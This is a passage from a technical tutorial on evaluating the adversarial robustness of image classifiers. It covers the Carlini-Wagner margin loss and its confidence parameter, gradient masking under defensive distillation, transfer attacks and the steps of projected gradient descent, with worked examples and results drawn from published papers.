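The attacker minimises both. In the untargeted form, the gradient always follows whichever wrong class leads at that moment.

For a fixed-budget attack, the evaluator drops the distance term and makes the distance a constraint:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \max\big(m(x+\delta,\, y),\, 0\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

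The evaluator no longer needs $c$ or the search for it, because only one term is left to minimise. The tanh variable is also unnecessary, because an attack that brings the image back within the budget after each step can clip the pixels at the same time. The loss is the only part of the original attack that remains, and any optimiser can minimise it.

A row labelled "CW" may come from this fixed-budget attack or from the original minimum-distance attack, which has an L2 version. That version is a poor test of an L-infinity budget because it keeps the Euclidean length of the perturbation small. It may change a few pixels by much more than $\epsilon$ even when changes of at most $\epsilon$ to many pixels would also have caused an error.

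The *mnist challenge* leaderboard, which ranks attacks on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, shows the loss and the optimiser as separate choices:

| Optimiser | Accuracy with cross-entropy | Accuracy with CW loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.36% | 96.40% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 92.52% | 93.04% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 random restarts | 89.62% | 89.71% |

On this network, extra steps and restarts lower accuracy by several points, while the CW loss is never better than cross-entropy and at most half a point worse.

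Code for the CW loss has to exclude the correct class when finding the highest wrong logit. The PGD code in *pgd attack* subtracts 10,000 from the correct class's logit so that it cannot be the maximum. Torchattacks multiplies that logit by zero, which works only if some wrong logit is positive. With a correct logit of 3 and wrong logits of −2 and −4, the margin is 5, but Torchattacks computes 3.

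If all the outputs are negative, the code computes 0 with no gradient, so the loss can't guide the attack. Some models return log-probabilities, which are never positive, so the attack would fail on all of these models. A quick check is to compute the margin for a few images by hand and compare it with the code's value.

### How the two gradients differ

Since a sign-based attack uses only the direction of the input gradient, the choice of loss matters when it changes that direction or reduces the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of cross-entropy as

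$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to $1 - p_y$. Dividing each of them by that total gives weights $q_i = p_i/(1-p_y)$ that add up to one, and the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y) \sum_{i\neq y} q_i\, \nabla_x (z_y - z_i)$$

The gradient of the margin has a single term, where $j$ is the wrong class with the highest logit:

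$$\nabla_x m = \nabla_x (z_y - z_j)$$

Cross-entropy therefore averages over all the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities, while the margin uses only the most probable one. The two attacks move every pixel in the same direction when there is only one wrong class, but they can move some pixels in different directions when there are more.

Suppose the correct class has a logit of 2 and wrong classes A and B have logits of 1 and 0.9. The weights are then 0.525 for A and 0.475 for B. Brightening one pixel by a small amount widens the correct class's lead over A at a rate of 1 and narrows its lead over B at a rate of 2. The weighted average change in the lead is $0.525 - 0.950 = -0.425$, so an attack on cross-entropy brightens the pixel. An attack on the margin darkens it, because the margin uses only the highest wrong logit, which is A's.

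Neither choice is always better. The margin attack targets the class that is currently closest, while the cross-entropy attack here favours the class that is easier to promote. If one wrong class leads the others by five logits or more, its weight in a three-class problem is above 0.99, and the two attacks will usually agree.

The factor $1 - p_y$ multiplies the whole cross-entropy gradient and shrinks as the model becomes more confident. For logits of 20, 5 and 4, with the first class correct, it is

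$$1 - p_y \approx e^{-15} + e^{-16} \approx 4 \times 10^{-7}$$

A sign-based attack still works with a gradient this small. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves the model's decision unchanged but lowers the probabilities of the wrong classes to about $e^{-150}$ (roughly $7 \times 10^{-66}$) and $e^{-160}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores both probabilities as zero and that gradient becomes zero. The margin rises from 15 to 150, and its gradient becomes ten times larger with the same signs.

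The gradient can become wrong well before that point. The 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so when the correct class leads by more than about 17 logits, its probability rounds to exactly 1. Software that computes $p_y - 1$ then multiplies the gradient of the correct logit by zero, while the wrong classes keep their tiny coefficients. The resulting gradient still favors raising the wrong logits but no longer favors lowering the correct one, and a check for all-zero gradients would miss this fault.

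Croce and Hein tested the effect of logit scale on a defended CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which never changes the model's decisions. Without the division, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. Rescaling alone gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of robustness.

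In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of the same defence, neural level sets, at 79.12 per cent under PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 40.07 per cent under PGD with the CW loss.

Gaps that large are rare. Yu and colleagues tested 15 models on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The CW loss gave lower accuracy than cross-entropy on 12, by less than 3 points for all except neural level sets. Cross-entropy gave lower accuracy on the other three, by up to a point, and on all five MNIST models, by up to a quarter of a point. Gowal and colleagues also found that the two losses perform about equally on most models.

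Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of cross-entropy to floating-point errors and show that suitably rescaling the logits makes the loss more effective. But rescaling also changes the weights $q_i$, and therefore the direction of the gradient, so the improvement could come from either the smaller floating-point errors or the change in direction.

The CW loss also depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too, which is one reason researchers later proposed scale-invariant losses.

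### Defensive distillation

The best-known failure of the cross-entropy gradient involved a defence called defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed as a way to smooth a network. It uses a temperature $T$, a number that divides the logits before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

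A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. The defender trains a network at a high temperature, often 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when deploying it.

Papernot and colleagues attacked the networks with a method that changes a few pixels by a large amount. They reported that its success rate fell from 95.89 to 0.45 per cent on MNIST and from 87.89 to 5.11 per cent on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.37 points. The gradients that the attack relied on shrank by a factor of up to $10^{30}$.

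Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, tested FGSM on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The attack succeeded 88.03 per cent of the time against an ordinary network and less than 1.5 per cent of the time against one distilled at temperature 100.

Papernot and colleagues argued that a high temperature makes the outputs less sensitive to the input because the derivative of each probability contains a factor of $1/T$. Their derivation holds the logits fixed. They expected the lower sensitivity to persist after the temperature returned to 1, but called this expectation an intuition that needed further analysis.

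But training still rewards confident answers, so a network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. When the defender removes the division, the large logits remain.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the L1 norm of the ten logits (the sum of their absolute values) on MNIST. It averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482, or about 48 per logit, on one distilled at temperature 100. Logits that large explain why the cross-entropy gradient vanished on distilled networks.

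In that paper, Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation by dividing the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradient and making two small changes to the few-pixel attack. The modified attack made the distilled network output the chosen target class for 96.4 per cent of images, changing about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on 86 per cent of images and changed an average of 45 pixels, so the distilled network was no harder to attack.

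Their later attack on the logits succeeded on every image under all three norms they tried, including L0, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Comparing 0.5 with 100 per cent somewhat overstates the improvement, because the earlier attack stopped after changing 112 pixels and the new one had no limit. The distances are more informative. On distilled MNIST networks, the new L0 attack changed an average of 19 pixels for a random target, far below the earlier attack's limit.

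| Random target | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, average L2 distance | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, average L-infinity distance | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, average L2 distance | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, average L-infinity distance | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no robustness. The MNIST results support this, since temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the average L2 distance across networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100. The conclusion fits CIFAR-10 less well, since the distances rose by roughly 80 per cent, though the average L-infinity distance was still below the usual budget of 8/255.

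Carlini and Wagner could not explain why FGSM still failed on distilled networks after they divided the logits by $T$. Papernot and colleagues showed that the adversarial images it should have found do exist. FGSM did not work when run directly on distilled networks, but the examples they computed with it on an undistilled substitute fooled the distilled networks at every temperature they tried. They suggested that distillation reduces the gradient only close to the training images.

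*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that attacks much simpler than Carlini and Wagner's, including a targeted gradient sign method, can also get past defensive distillation. FGSM's failure against distillation may therefore depend on how the attacker applies it.

Papernot and McDaniel, who helped invent the defence, accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could now evade the original method, and gave gradient masking as one reason. They proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds a class for suspicious inputs. They tested it only on MNIST, and some settings of an optimisation attack still evaded it.

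*Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the open-source attack library SecML-Torch, reproduces the original failure. It downloads a distilled MNIST network and runs 200 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, with a budget of 0.3 and a step size of 0.005, but accuracy stays at 100 per cent. The steps add up to 1.0, more than three times the budget, so the attack doesn't fail because the steps are too small.

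The tutorial then replaces cross-entropy with the difference between logits, changing no other setting, and accuracy falls to zero. Adversarial examples computed on the teacher, the first of the two networks, also reduce the distilled network's accuracy to zero. The tutorial uses only three test images, so it shows the cause of the failure but does not usefully estimate robust accuracy.

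## Setting the confidence parameter

With $\kappa$ at 0, the CW loss stops falling as soon as a wrong class takes the lead. Carlini and Wagner included the parameter so that an attacker could aim for a wider lead. They left it at 0 in their main experiments and raised it only to produce adversarial examples that would also fool a second model. In a white-box test with a fixed budget, the attack in a row labeled "CW+", with $\kappa = 50$, is usually no stronger than the one in the "CW" row above it, though it is easy to mistake for a stronger version.

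### Where the loss goes flat

The full loss, in its targeted and untargeted forms, is

$$f_{\text{targeted}} = \max\!\left(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\right), \qquad f_{\text{untargeted}} = \max(m,\, -\kappa)$$

In the untargeted form, $-m$ is the wrong class's lead, the amount by which the highest wrong-class logit exceeds the correct class's logit. While the lead is below $\kappa$, the loss equals the margin $m$ and falls by the same amount as the lead grows. Once the lead reaches $\kappa$, the loss stays at $-\kappa$ and its gradient is zero, so a sign-based attack stops changing the image.

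Suppose an attack that never stopped would produce five successive images with leads of −6, −2, +1, +7 and +12. The loss at each image would be:

| Lead of the wrong class | $\kappa = 0$ | $\kappa = 5$ | $\kappa = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | 0 (stops) | −1 | −1 |
| +7 | not reached | −5 (stops) | −7 |
| +12 | not reached | not reached | −12 |

With $\kappa = 5$ the attack ends at a lead of 7, because it moves in whole steps and overshoots 5. With $\kappa = 50$ the lead is still growing when the attack reaches its step limit. An attack on the plain margin $m$, with no floor, would follow the same path as $\kappa = 50$ here, since the lead never gets near 50.

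In the targeted form, the target's logit has to lead every other class's by $\kappa$, but in the untargeted form a wrong class only has to lead the correct one by $\kappa$. If the correct class has a logit of 0 and two wrong classes have 10 and 9.9, the untargeted lead is 10, yet the model gives its top class a probability of only about 52 per cent. An evaluator who needs confident errors should therefore use the targeted form.

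### Why kappa drops out of a white-box score

Take a deterministic model and two runs of PGD that have the same starting point and step rule and differ only in $\kappa$, which is 0 or more in both. As long as the model is right, $m > 0 \ge -\kappa$, so

$$\max(m, -\kappa) = m \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nabla_x \max(m, -\kappa) = \nabla_x m$$

Neither expression on the right contains $\kappa$, so the two runs have the same loss and gradient, take the same step and arrive at the same next image. If the model still classifies that image correctly, the next step is also the same. The runs can diverge only after they reach an image with $m \le 0$, which already counts as an error under the definition of robust accuracy given earlier.

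Let $T$ be the first step at which $m \le 0$. All values of $\kappa \ge 0$ give the same images up to step $T$, and therefore the same $T$. If the evaluator counts an image as broken when any step produces an error, the result depends only on whether $T$ falls within the permitted number of steps, so the choice of $\kappa$ cannot change the measured robust accuracy.

The proof also covers the plain margin, which is equivalent to an infinite $\kappa$. It still holds with momentum and adaptive step sizes, because these depend on past gradients and losses, which are the same in the runs being compared until the first error. If the attack uses restarts, those runs need the same random starting points.

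The result does not hold for a negative $\kappa$. With $\kappa = -3$, the loss becomes flat once the correct class's lead falls to 3, and the attack in the table would stop at a lead of −2 without causing an error. The result also does not hold for the original minimum-distance attack, which reports a distance instead of a count, because the nearest image with a lead of 50 is generally further away than the nearest image with any positive lead.

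The white-box results that Mądry and colleagues report for their adversarially trained MNIST network agree with the proof. After 40 steps from one starting point, accuracy was 94.0 per cent for CW and 93.9 per cent for CW+. If they used all 10,000 test images, the gap is between one and about twenty images, allowing for rounding. Their PGD starts from a random point, so two runs could easily differ by that much. On the same network, 20 restarts lowered the accuracy under 40-step PGD on cross-entropy by 2.8 points.

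### When the first error is not enough

Some evaluations do not count every error the attack finds. In those, $\kappa$ can matter, though not always in the expected direction.

A larger $\kappa$ can make the attack fail when the code scores only the final image, as does *pgd_attack.py*, the attack script for a CIFAR-10 challenge that Mądry and colleagues ran. With $\kappa = 0$ and plain sign steps, the image stops changing once it is misclassified, so the final image is misclassified too. With a larger $\kappa$, the image keeps changing, and a step of fixed size may carry it back into the correct class. If the wrong class's lead over the correct class were −2, +1 and −0.5 at successive steps, the attack with $\kappa = 0$ would end at +1 and succeed, while the attack with $\kappa = 50$ would end at −0.5 and fail.

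Under this scoring rule, $\kappa = 0$ gives an accuracy no higher than any larger value does, provided the starting points are the same. The slight advantage of CW+ in Mądry and colleagues' table therefore cannot come from $\kappa$ in this way either. Momentum removes the guarantee because it can keep the image moving after the gradient has vanished. It is better to check the prediction at every step and keep any image the model gets wrong. This adds almost no computation, since computing the gradient already produces the logits.

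Rounding pixel values when an image is saved can undo an error with a very small lead. Rounding moves each value by at most half a level, which is one sixteenth of a budget of 8/255. If the model is roughly linear near the image, rounding can therefore change the margin by at most one sixteenth as much as the full budget could. If the full budget can move the margin by 8 logits, a lead of half a logit is safe, and $\kappa = 1$ would be more than enough.

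Carlini and Wagner note that rounding rarely affects FGSM at a budget of 0.1 and matters mainly for the much smaller changes their own attack finds. An evaluator can also avoid rounding by starting from the original image and changing pixel values in whole levels, for example 2/255 at a time, so that every image along the way is valid.

The proof fails more thoroughly for a model that adds random noise. Two runs can get different gradients at the same image, and the model may misclassify that image on one try and classify it correctly on the next. Suppose the noise added to the margin is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 logits. If the wrong class leads by 1 logit on average, the model makes an error 69 per cent of the time. With an average lead of 7, it does so 99.98 per cent of the time. A larger $\kappa$ will therefore lower the measured accuracy if the evaluator classifies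 each final image again.

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, show how fragile adversarial examples that barely succeed can be. They attacked ordinary networks with PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, both tuned to make the smallest possible change, reducing accuracy to zero. Slightly perturbing the attacked images before classifying them restored accuracy to about 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 70 per cent on ImageNet, not far below the networks' ordinary accuracies of 93.56 and 76.13 per cent.

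Adding random noise, compressing the image and reducing the number of colours all recovered the correct label about equally well. The last two involve no randomness, so the recovery did not depend on chance. The attacker had optimised against one model, and the defender was running a slightly different one. An attacker who knew nothing about the defence could still defeat it by aiming for a more confident error, which requires a larger change to the image. In a white-box test, though, the evaluator knows about the defence and should include it in the attack.

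The remaining case is a system that declines to answer when its confidence is low. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) counts an output as a misclassification only if it is neither the correct class nor a rejection. It penalizes rejections separately, and the penalty can depend on how far the attacker moved the input. The first image with a negative margin may then be useless to the attacker, because the system rejects it.

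For a targeted attack on a model with $C$ classes, a lead of $\kappa$ over every other class guarantees a confidence of at least

$$p_t \ge \frac{1}{1 + (C-1)\,e^{-\kappa}}$$

With ten classes, a logit margin of $\kappa$ guarantees a softmax confidence of at least 94.3 per cent for $\kappa = 5$ and 99.96 per cent for $\kappa = 10$. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Pang, Du and colleagues, 2017) uses $\kappa = 10$ for its high-confidence attack and reports confidences above 99 per cent. It measures how well confidence alone separates normal images from adversarial ones using the AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random normal image above a random adversarial one. An AUC of 100 per cent is perfect and 50 per cent is chance.

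On ordinarily trained networks, the AUC under the plain Carlini-Wagner attack was 98.6 per cent for MNIST and 99.5 per cent for CIFAR-10. With $\kappa = 10$ it fell to 0.0 on both. Nearly every adversarial image had a higher confidence than the normal images, so a confidence threshold would have rejected the normal images before the adversarial ones.

Raising $\kappa$ is a good test of a confidence threshold but a poor test of other detectors. On the same networks, Pang and colleagues tested a detector that compares an image's internal features with those of the training images. Its AUC under the high-confidence attack was still 91.1 per cent on MNIST and 75.4 per cent on CIFAR-10. When they added the detector's score to the attack's loss, the detector scored almost every adversarial example as more typical than half of the training images.

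*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) also attacks the classifier and the rejection rule together. Across three rejection methods and two datasets, fooling both required an average L-infinity change 2.1 to 3.4 times as large as fooling the classifier alone. An evaluation that ignores the rejection rule can therefore overstate the attacker's success by counting rejected images as errors, or understate it by using an attack that never tries to get past the rule.

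### What a larger kappa buys

A transfer attack has the same problem as an attack on a disturbed image, usually more severely, because the target model's class boundaries differ from the source model's. A large lead on the source model can help the adversarial example stay misclassified despite that difference.

Carlini and Wagner tested how $\kappa$ affects transferability using two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. They computed adversarial examples on one network, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 40, and tried them on the other. The success rate rose linearly with $\kappa$ and levelled off near 100 per cent at about $\kappa = 20$. When the second network used defensive distillation, the success rate reached 100 per cent only at $\kappa = 40$.

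This is probably because distillation moved the class boundaries further from those of the ordinary network. The distilled network's very large logits do not explain it, because the confidence parameter applies to the source model's logits, and multiplying the target's logits by a constant changes none of its decisions.

*EAD* (2017) introduced a variant of the attack that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes, and repeated the transfer experiment from an ordinary to a distilled MNIST network. The Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate peaked at about 88 per cent, at $\kappa = 40$, while the variant's reached nearly 99 per cent at $\kappa = 50$. A high $\kappa$ clearly helped in both experiments, but it does not guarantee the 100 per cent success that Carlini and Wagner found.

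Carlini and Wagner proposed transferring high-confidence examples as a standard test for new defences. The defender computes the examples on an undefended model and has to show that they fail on the defended one. Since the attack never uses the defended model's gradients, masking them doesn't protect the model. Passing the test proves little by itself, because the two models may have different decision boundaries.

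Sharma and Chen (2017) ran such a test on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*. They used the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack on 1,000 test images. The source was either one or three ordinary networks of the same architecture. The table shows how often the examples fooled the defended network and, for the targeted attack on three sources, the average largest pixel change.

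| $\kappa$ | Three sources, targeted | Three sources, untargeted | One source, targeted | One source, untargeted | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.548 |
| 30 | 69.4% | 71.3% | 4.8% | 8.5% | 0.871 |
| 50 | 92.9% | 99.1% | 51.5% | 46.9% | 0.987 |
| 70 | 34.8% | 99.0% | 75.8% | 89.7% | 0.994 |

Both $\kappa$ and the number of source networks have a large effect. At $\kappa = 30$, using three source networks instead of one raised the targeted success rate from 4.8 to 69.4 per cent.

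Setting $\kappa$ too high can lower the success rate, as the fall to 34.8 per cent at $\kappa = 70$ shows. This is probably because, for many images, no valid change gives the chosen class a lead of 70 on all three networks at once, so the attack returns no adversarial example. The largest pixel change was already close to 1, the maximum on the pixel scale, and the success rate with a single source was still rising.

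The last column also limits what these results show about robustness. Sharma and Chen dropped the budget of 0.3 because they doubted that the L-infinity norm measures visible change well. At $\kappa = 50$ the average largest change was 0.99, more than three times that budget. Mądry and colleagues had trained the network to resist changes of up to 0.3, so its failure at 0.99 does not contradict their results. The experiments of Carlini and Wagner and those in *EAD* also let the attack change the image as much as the requested lead required, so $\kappa$ and the size of the change rose together, and neither set of experiments separates their effects.

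All of these sweeps are from 2016 and 2017 and use MNIST. A more recent theoretical result fits the same pattern without testing the CW loss. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) derives a lower bound on the share of models that a targeted example will fool:

$$\text{transfer rate} \ge \max\!\left(1 - \frac{2\bar\kappa}{\gamma^2},\; 0\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is an idealised margin in favour of the target class, and $\bar\kappa$ is an upper limit on the average of a discrepancy term that varies between models. Despite the symbol, $\bar\kappa$ is unrelated to the confidence parameter. With $\bar\kappa = 0.08$, increasing $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the bound from 36 to 75 per cent. The bound assumes that $\bar\kappa$ stays fixed as the margin grows, which might not hold for an attack that exploits the peculiarities of one source model.

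### Transfer within a fixed budget

Under a fixed budget, a large $\kappa$ cannot buy a larger change than the budget allows. It can only make the attack use steps and budget that a smaller $\kappa$ would have left unused. Mądry and colleagues measured transfer on these terms, from an independently trained copy of each defended network:

| Attack on the copy | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
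|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.8% | 67.0% |
| PGD on cross-entropy (40 steps on MNIST, 7 on CIFAR-10) | 96.0% | 64.2% |
| CW (40 steps on MNIST, 30 on CIFAR-10) | 97.0% | 78.7% |
| CW+ (40 steps) | 96.4% | not reported |

On MNIST, raising $\kappa$ to 50 lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, compared with 0.1 in the white-box test. The drop is small in absolute terms, but the network already misclassified 1.2 per cent of ordinary images, and the errors added by the attack rose by a third, from 1.8 to 2.4 points. PGD on cross-entropy still lowered accuracy slightly more than CW+. When the source network had a different architecture, FGSM lowered accuracy the most, to 95.4 per cent, compared with 95.7 for CW+ and 96.4 for PGD.

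On CIFAR-10, CW beat FGSM by more than nine points in the white-box test but does almost twelve points worse here. The paper gives no $\kappa$ for the plain CW rows, but the default of 0 would explain the reversal. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, even when a smaller change would be enough. CW with $\kappa = 0$ stops as soon as the copy makes an error, so the image only just crosses the copy's boundary and may not cross the target's.

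A CW+ row for CIFAR-10 would have tested this explanation directly. The nearest substitute is the CIFAR-10 challenge run by Mądry and colleagues, in which entrants attacked a network whose weights were secret. Of the organisers' own four entries, only the three that used a public, adversarially trained network as the source are comparable with the table above. One of these, PGD on the CW loss, left an accuracy of 64.38 per cent, more than 14 points below the 78.7 per cent in the paper. The challenge's public code sets the confidence margin to 50.

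This comparison is only suggestive, because the networks differ and the leaderboard does not give the number of steps or confirm the value of $\kappa$ for that entry. Still, the other attacks gave nearly the same results in both settings. FGSM left accuracy at 67.25 per cent in the challenge (on the CW loss) and 67.0 per cent in the paper, and PGD on cross-entropy left it at 63.39 and 64.2 per cent. Only the CW result changed much. Even then, the CW loss left accuracy a point higher than cross-entropy did, so a large $\kappa$ seems to have removed a weakness of the CW loss without making it the stronger attack.

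The choice of source network can matter more than $\kappa$. In the transfer part of the *mnist challenge*, PGD reduced accuracy to 97.79 per cent when run on a single adversarially trained network and to 93.54 per cent when run on three independently trained copies. FGSM on the CW loss reduced it to 96.08 per cent with an ordinarily trained source and to 94.36 per cent with a source of another architecture. The gap between the two FGSM results comes entirely from the source, because $\kappa$ does not affect a single-step attack as long as the source classifies the image correctly.

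### The units of kappa and the line of code

A value of $\kappa$ means nothing without the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant $a$ turns the loss into

$$\max(a\,m,\, -\kappa) = a\,\max\!\left(m,\, -\frac{\kappa}{a}\right)$$

A $\kappa$ of 50 on the rescaled model therefore sets the same requirement for the image as a $\kappa$ of $50/a$ on the original. Of Carlini and Wagner's two MNIST networks, the distilled one had logits about 83 times as large as the ordinary one's. A lead of 20 is far outside the usual range of the ordinary network's logits, but it is less than half the size of a typical logit on the distilled network. An attack on the distilled network would need a $\kappa$ of roughly 1,660 to match a $\kappa$ of 20 on the ordinary one.

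Confidence thresholds also depend on the scale of the logits. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* points out that dividing the logits by a temperature can change which of two images has the higher confidence. After rescaling the logits, the evaluator has to choose both the threshold and $\kappa$ again.

In *pgd_attack.py*, the parameter appears as a bare number:

`loss = -tf.nn.relu(correct_logit - wrong_logit + 50)`

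The difference between the two logits is the margin $m$, and relu replaces negative numbers with zero. The line therefore computes

$$-\max(m + 50,\, 0) = -\max(m,\, -50) - 50$$

This is the CW loss with $\kappa = 50$, a reversed sign and a constant subtracted. The sign is reversed because the script maximises its loss, adding the sign of the gradient at each step as it does for cross-entropy. The constant has no gradient and affects only the printed value. For the five leads in the earlier example, the script's loss would be −56, −52, −49, −43 and −38. A loss of −50 means that the correct class and the highest wrong one are tied, and 0 means that the lead has reached 50.

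Small edits to this line can disable the attack. Dropping the leading minus sign produces the sign error described earlier. Writing "− 50" instead of "+ 50" makes the gradient zero unless the correct class leads by more than 50 logits, so on most models the attack never moves the image from its starting point and accuracy stays high. In a table of results, either mistake can be mistaken for robustness, but running the attack on an undefended model will reveal it.

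The script has no setting for $\kappa$. Its configuration file only lets the user choose between cross-entropy and "cw", so a result labelled "CW" from the unmodified code corresponds to what Mądry and colleagues' paper calls CW+. This difference in labels matters little for white-box rows but could easily mislead someone comparing transfer rows from two papers.

Libraries can also differ in what they count as a success. Torchattacks, whose version of the attack minimises distance, counts any image the model misclassifies, without checking whether the lead has reached $\kappa$. Setting $\kappa = 50$ therefore does not guarantee an example with a lead of 50, and anyone who needs confident examples should measure the lead on the returned images.

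### Choosing a value

For a white-box test within a fixed budget, the evaluator can use the plain margin or a $\kappa$ larger than any lead the attack reaches. On a deterministic model, neither finds more errors than $\kappa = 0$, but both keep widening the lead after the first error. This helps if the images will later be rounded or have noise added. The code should record an error if one occurs at any step and save the misclassified image with the largest lead. Trying new starting points is a better use of computation than running several values of $\kappa$ from the same ones.

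Several values of $\kappa$ are worth trying for transfer. A practical way to choose them is to run the plain-margin attack on the source model first, note the leads it reaches within the budget, and space the values between 0 and the largest of these leads. Larger values would only repeat the plain-margin run. The evaluator can combine all the runs image by image to get an upper bound on robust accuracy. But to estimate what a real attacker without access to the target could do, the evaluator should choose $\kappa$ on a third model, because that attacker could not see which value worked best on the target.

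## Optimising the loss with projected gradient descent

PGD computes a new gradient after every step, so it can change direction during the search and find errors that FGSM's single step jumps over. It needs more computation than FGSM, and the evaluator has to choose a step size, a number of steps and a number of starting points.

### The attack step by step

Let $x$ be an image that the model correctly classifies as $y$. The settings are the budget $\epsilon$, step size $\alpha$, number of steps $K$ and number of starts $R$.

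1. Draw a random change for each pixel value, uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Add it to $x$ and clip the result to the range 0 to 1. Call this image $x'$.
2. Compute the logits at $x'$. If the margin $m$ is zero or negative, save $x'$ as an adversarial example and stop.
3. Compute the gradient $g$ of the CW loss, $\max(m, -\kappa)$, with respect to the pixel values of $x'$.
4. Move every pixel value by $\alpha$ against the sign of its entry in $g$.
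5. Project the image back into the budget: wherever a pixel value is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, set it to the nearest permitted value.
6. Clip the pixel values to the range 0 to 1.
7. Return to step 2 until the run has taken $K$ steps, and check the last image too.
8. If the run has found no error, return to step 1 with a new random change, until all $R$ starts are used up. Only then count the image as robust to this attack.

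Steps 3 to 6 amount to a single update:

$$x' \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{[x-\epsilon,\,x+\epsilon]}\big(x' - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x'}\max(m,-\kappa)\big)\Big)$$

The projection and the clipping can come in either order, because the original image is itself valid.

Step 2 checks every image, whereas *pgd_attack.py* returns only the last one. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) check for an error at every step of every restart. Gowal and colleagues' version starts with the original image as the best so far and replaces it only when it finds a better one, so it never returns an image that is worse for the attacker than the original.

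The table compares the attack with FGSM and with Carlini and Wagner's original method. The compute figure for the original method is for the long search Carlini and Wagner used to compare objectives.

| | FGSM | PGD on the CW loss | Original CW attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any error within the budget | Any error within the budget | The smallest change that produces a chosen class |
| Loss | Usually cross-entropy | CW loss | Distance plus $c$ times the CW loss |
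| Steps | One, of size $\epsilon$ | Usually tens to hundreds, from one or more random starts | 10,000 Adam steps for each of 20 values of $c$ |
| Constraint | The step size keeps to the budget; clipping keeps pixels valid | Projection and clipping after every step | No budget; the tanh variable keeps pixels valid |
| Gradients per image | 1 | Up to $K \times R$, e.g. 2,000 for 100 steps and 20 starts | 200,000 |

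### Where one step fails and two succeed

Let $d$ be the attacker's change along some direction, as a fraction of the budget, so that it lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the margin along this direction is

$$m(d) = 4(d-0.5)^2 - 0.2$$

The model makes an error when $d$ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. At the original image, $d = 0$, the margin is 0.8 and its slope is −4, so a linear approximation predicts a margin of −3.2 after a full step to $d = 1$. But the margin starts to rise again at $d = 0.5$, and FGSM's full step returns it to 0.8.

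PGD with a step size of 0.25, also starting from $d = 0$, first moves to 0.25, where the margin is 0.05 and still falling. The second step reaches 0.5, where the margin is −0.2 and the model misclassifies the input. FGSM fails and PGD succeeds with either loss, because the choice of loss makes no difference when there is only one wrong class.

PGD can fail on the same curve if the step size is wrong. With a step of 0.8, it moves from 0 to 0.8, where the margin is 0.16 and the slope is positive, so the next step takes it back to 0. It alternates between these two points no matter how many steps it runs. With a step of 0.01, it needs 28 steps to reach a misclassified point, so a run of 20 steps ends at a margin of 0.16 and the image is counted as robust.

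Random starts can partly make up for a step that is too large. With a step of 0.8, about 51 per cent of starting points between −1 and 1 lead to an error. Five independent random starts would find an error about 97 per cent of the time.

### Step size and number of steps

A run of $K$ steps can move a pixel value by at most $K\alpha$. A run that starts from the original image can reach the edge of the budget only if $K\alpha$ is at least $\epsilon$. After a random start, a pixel value may have to cross the whole permitted range, which is up to $2\epsilon$ wide.

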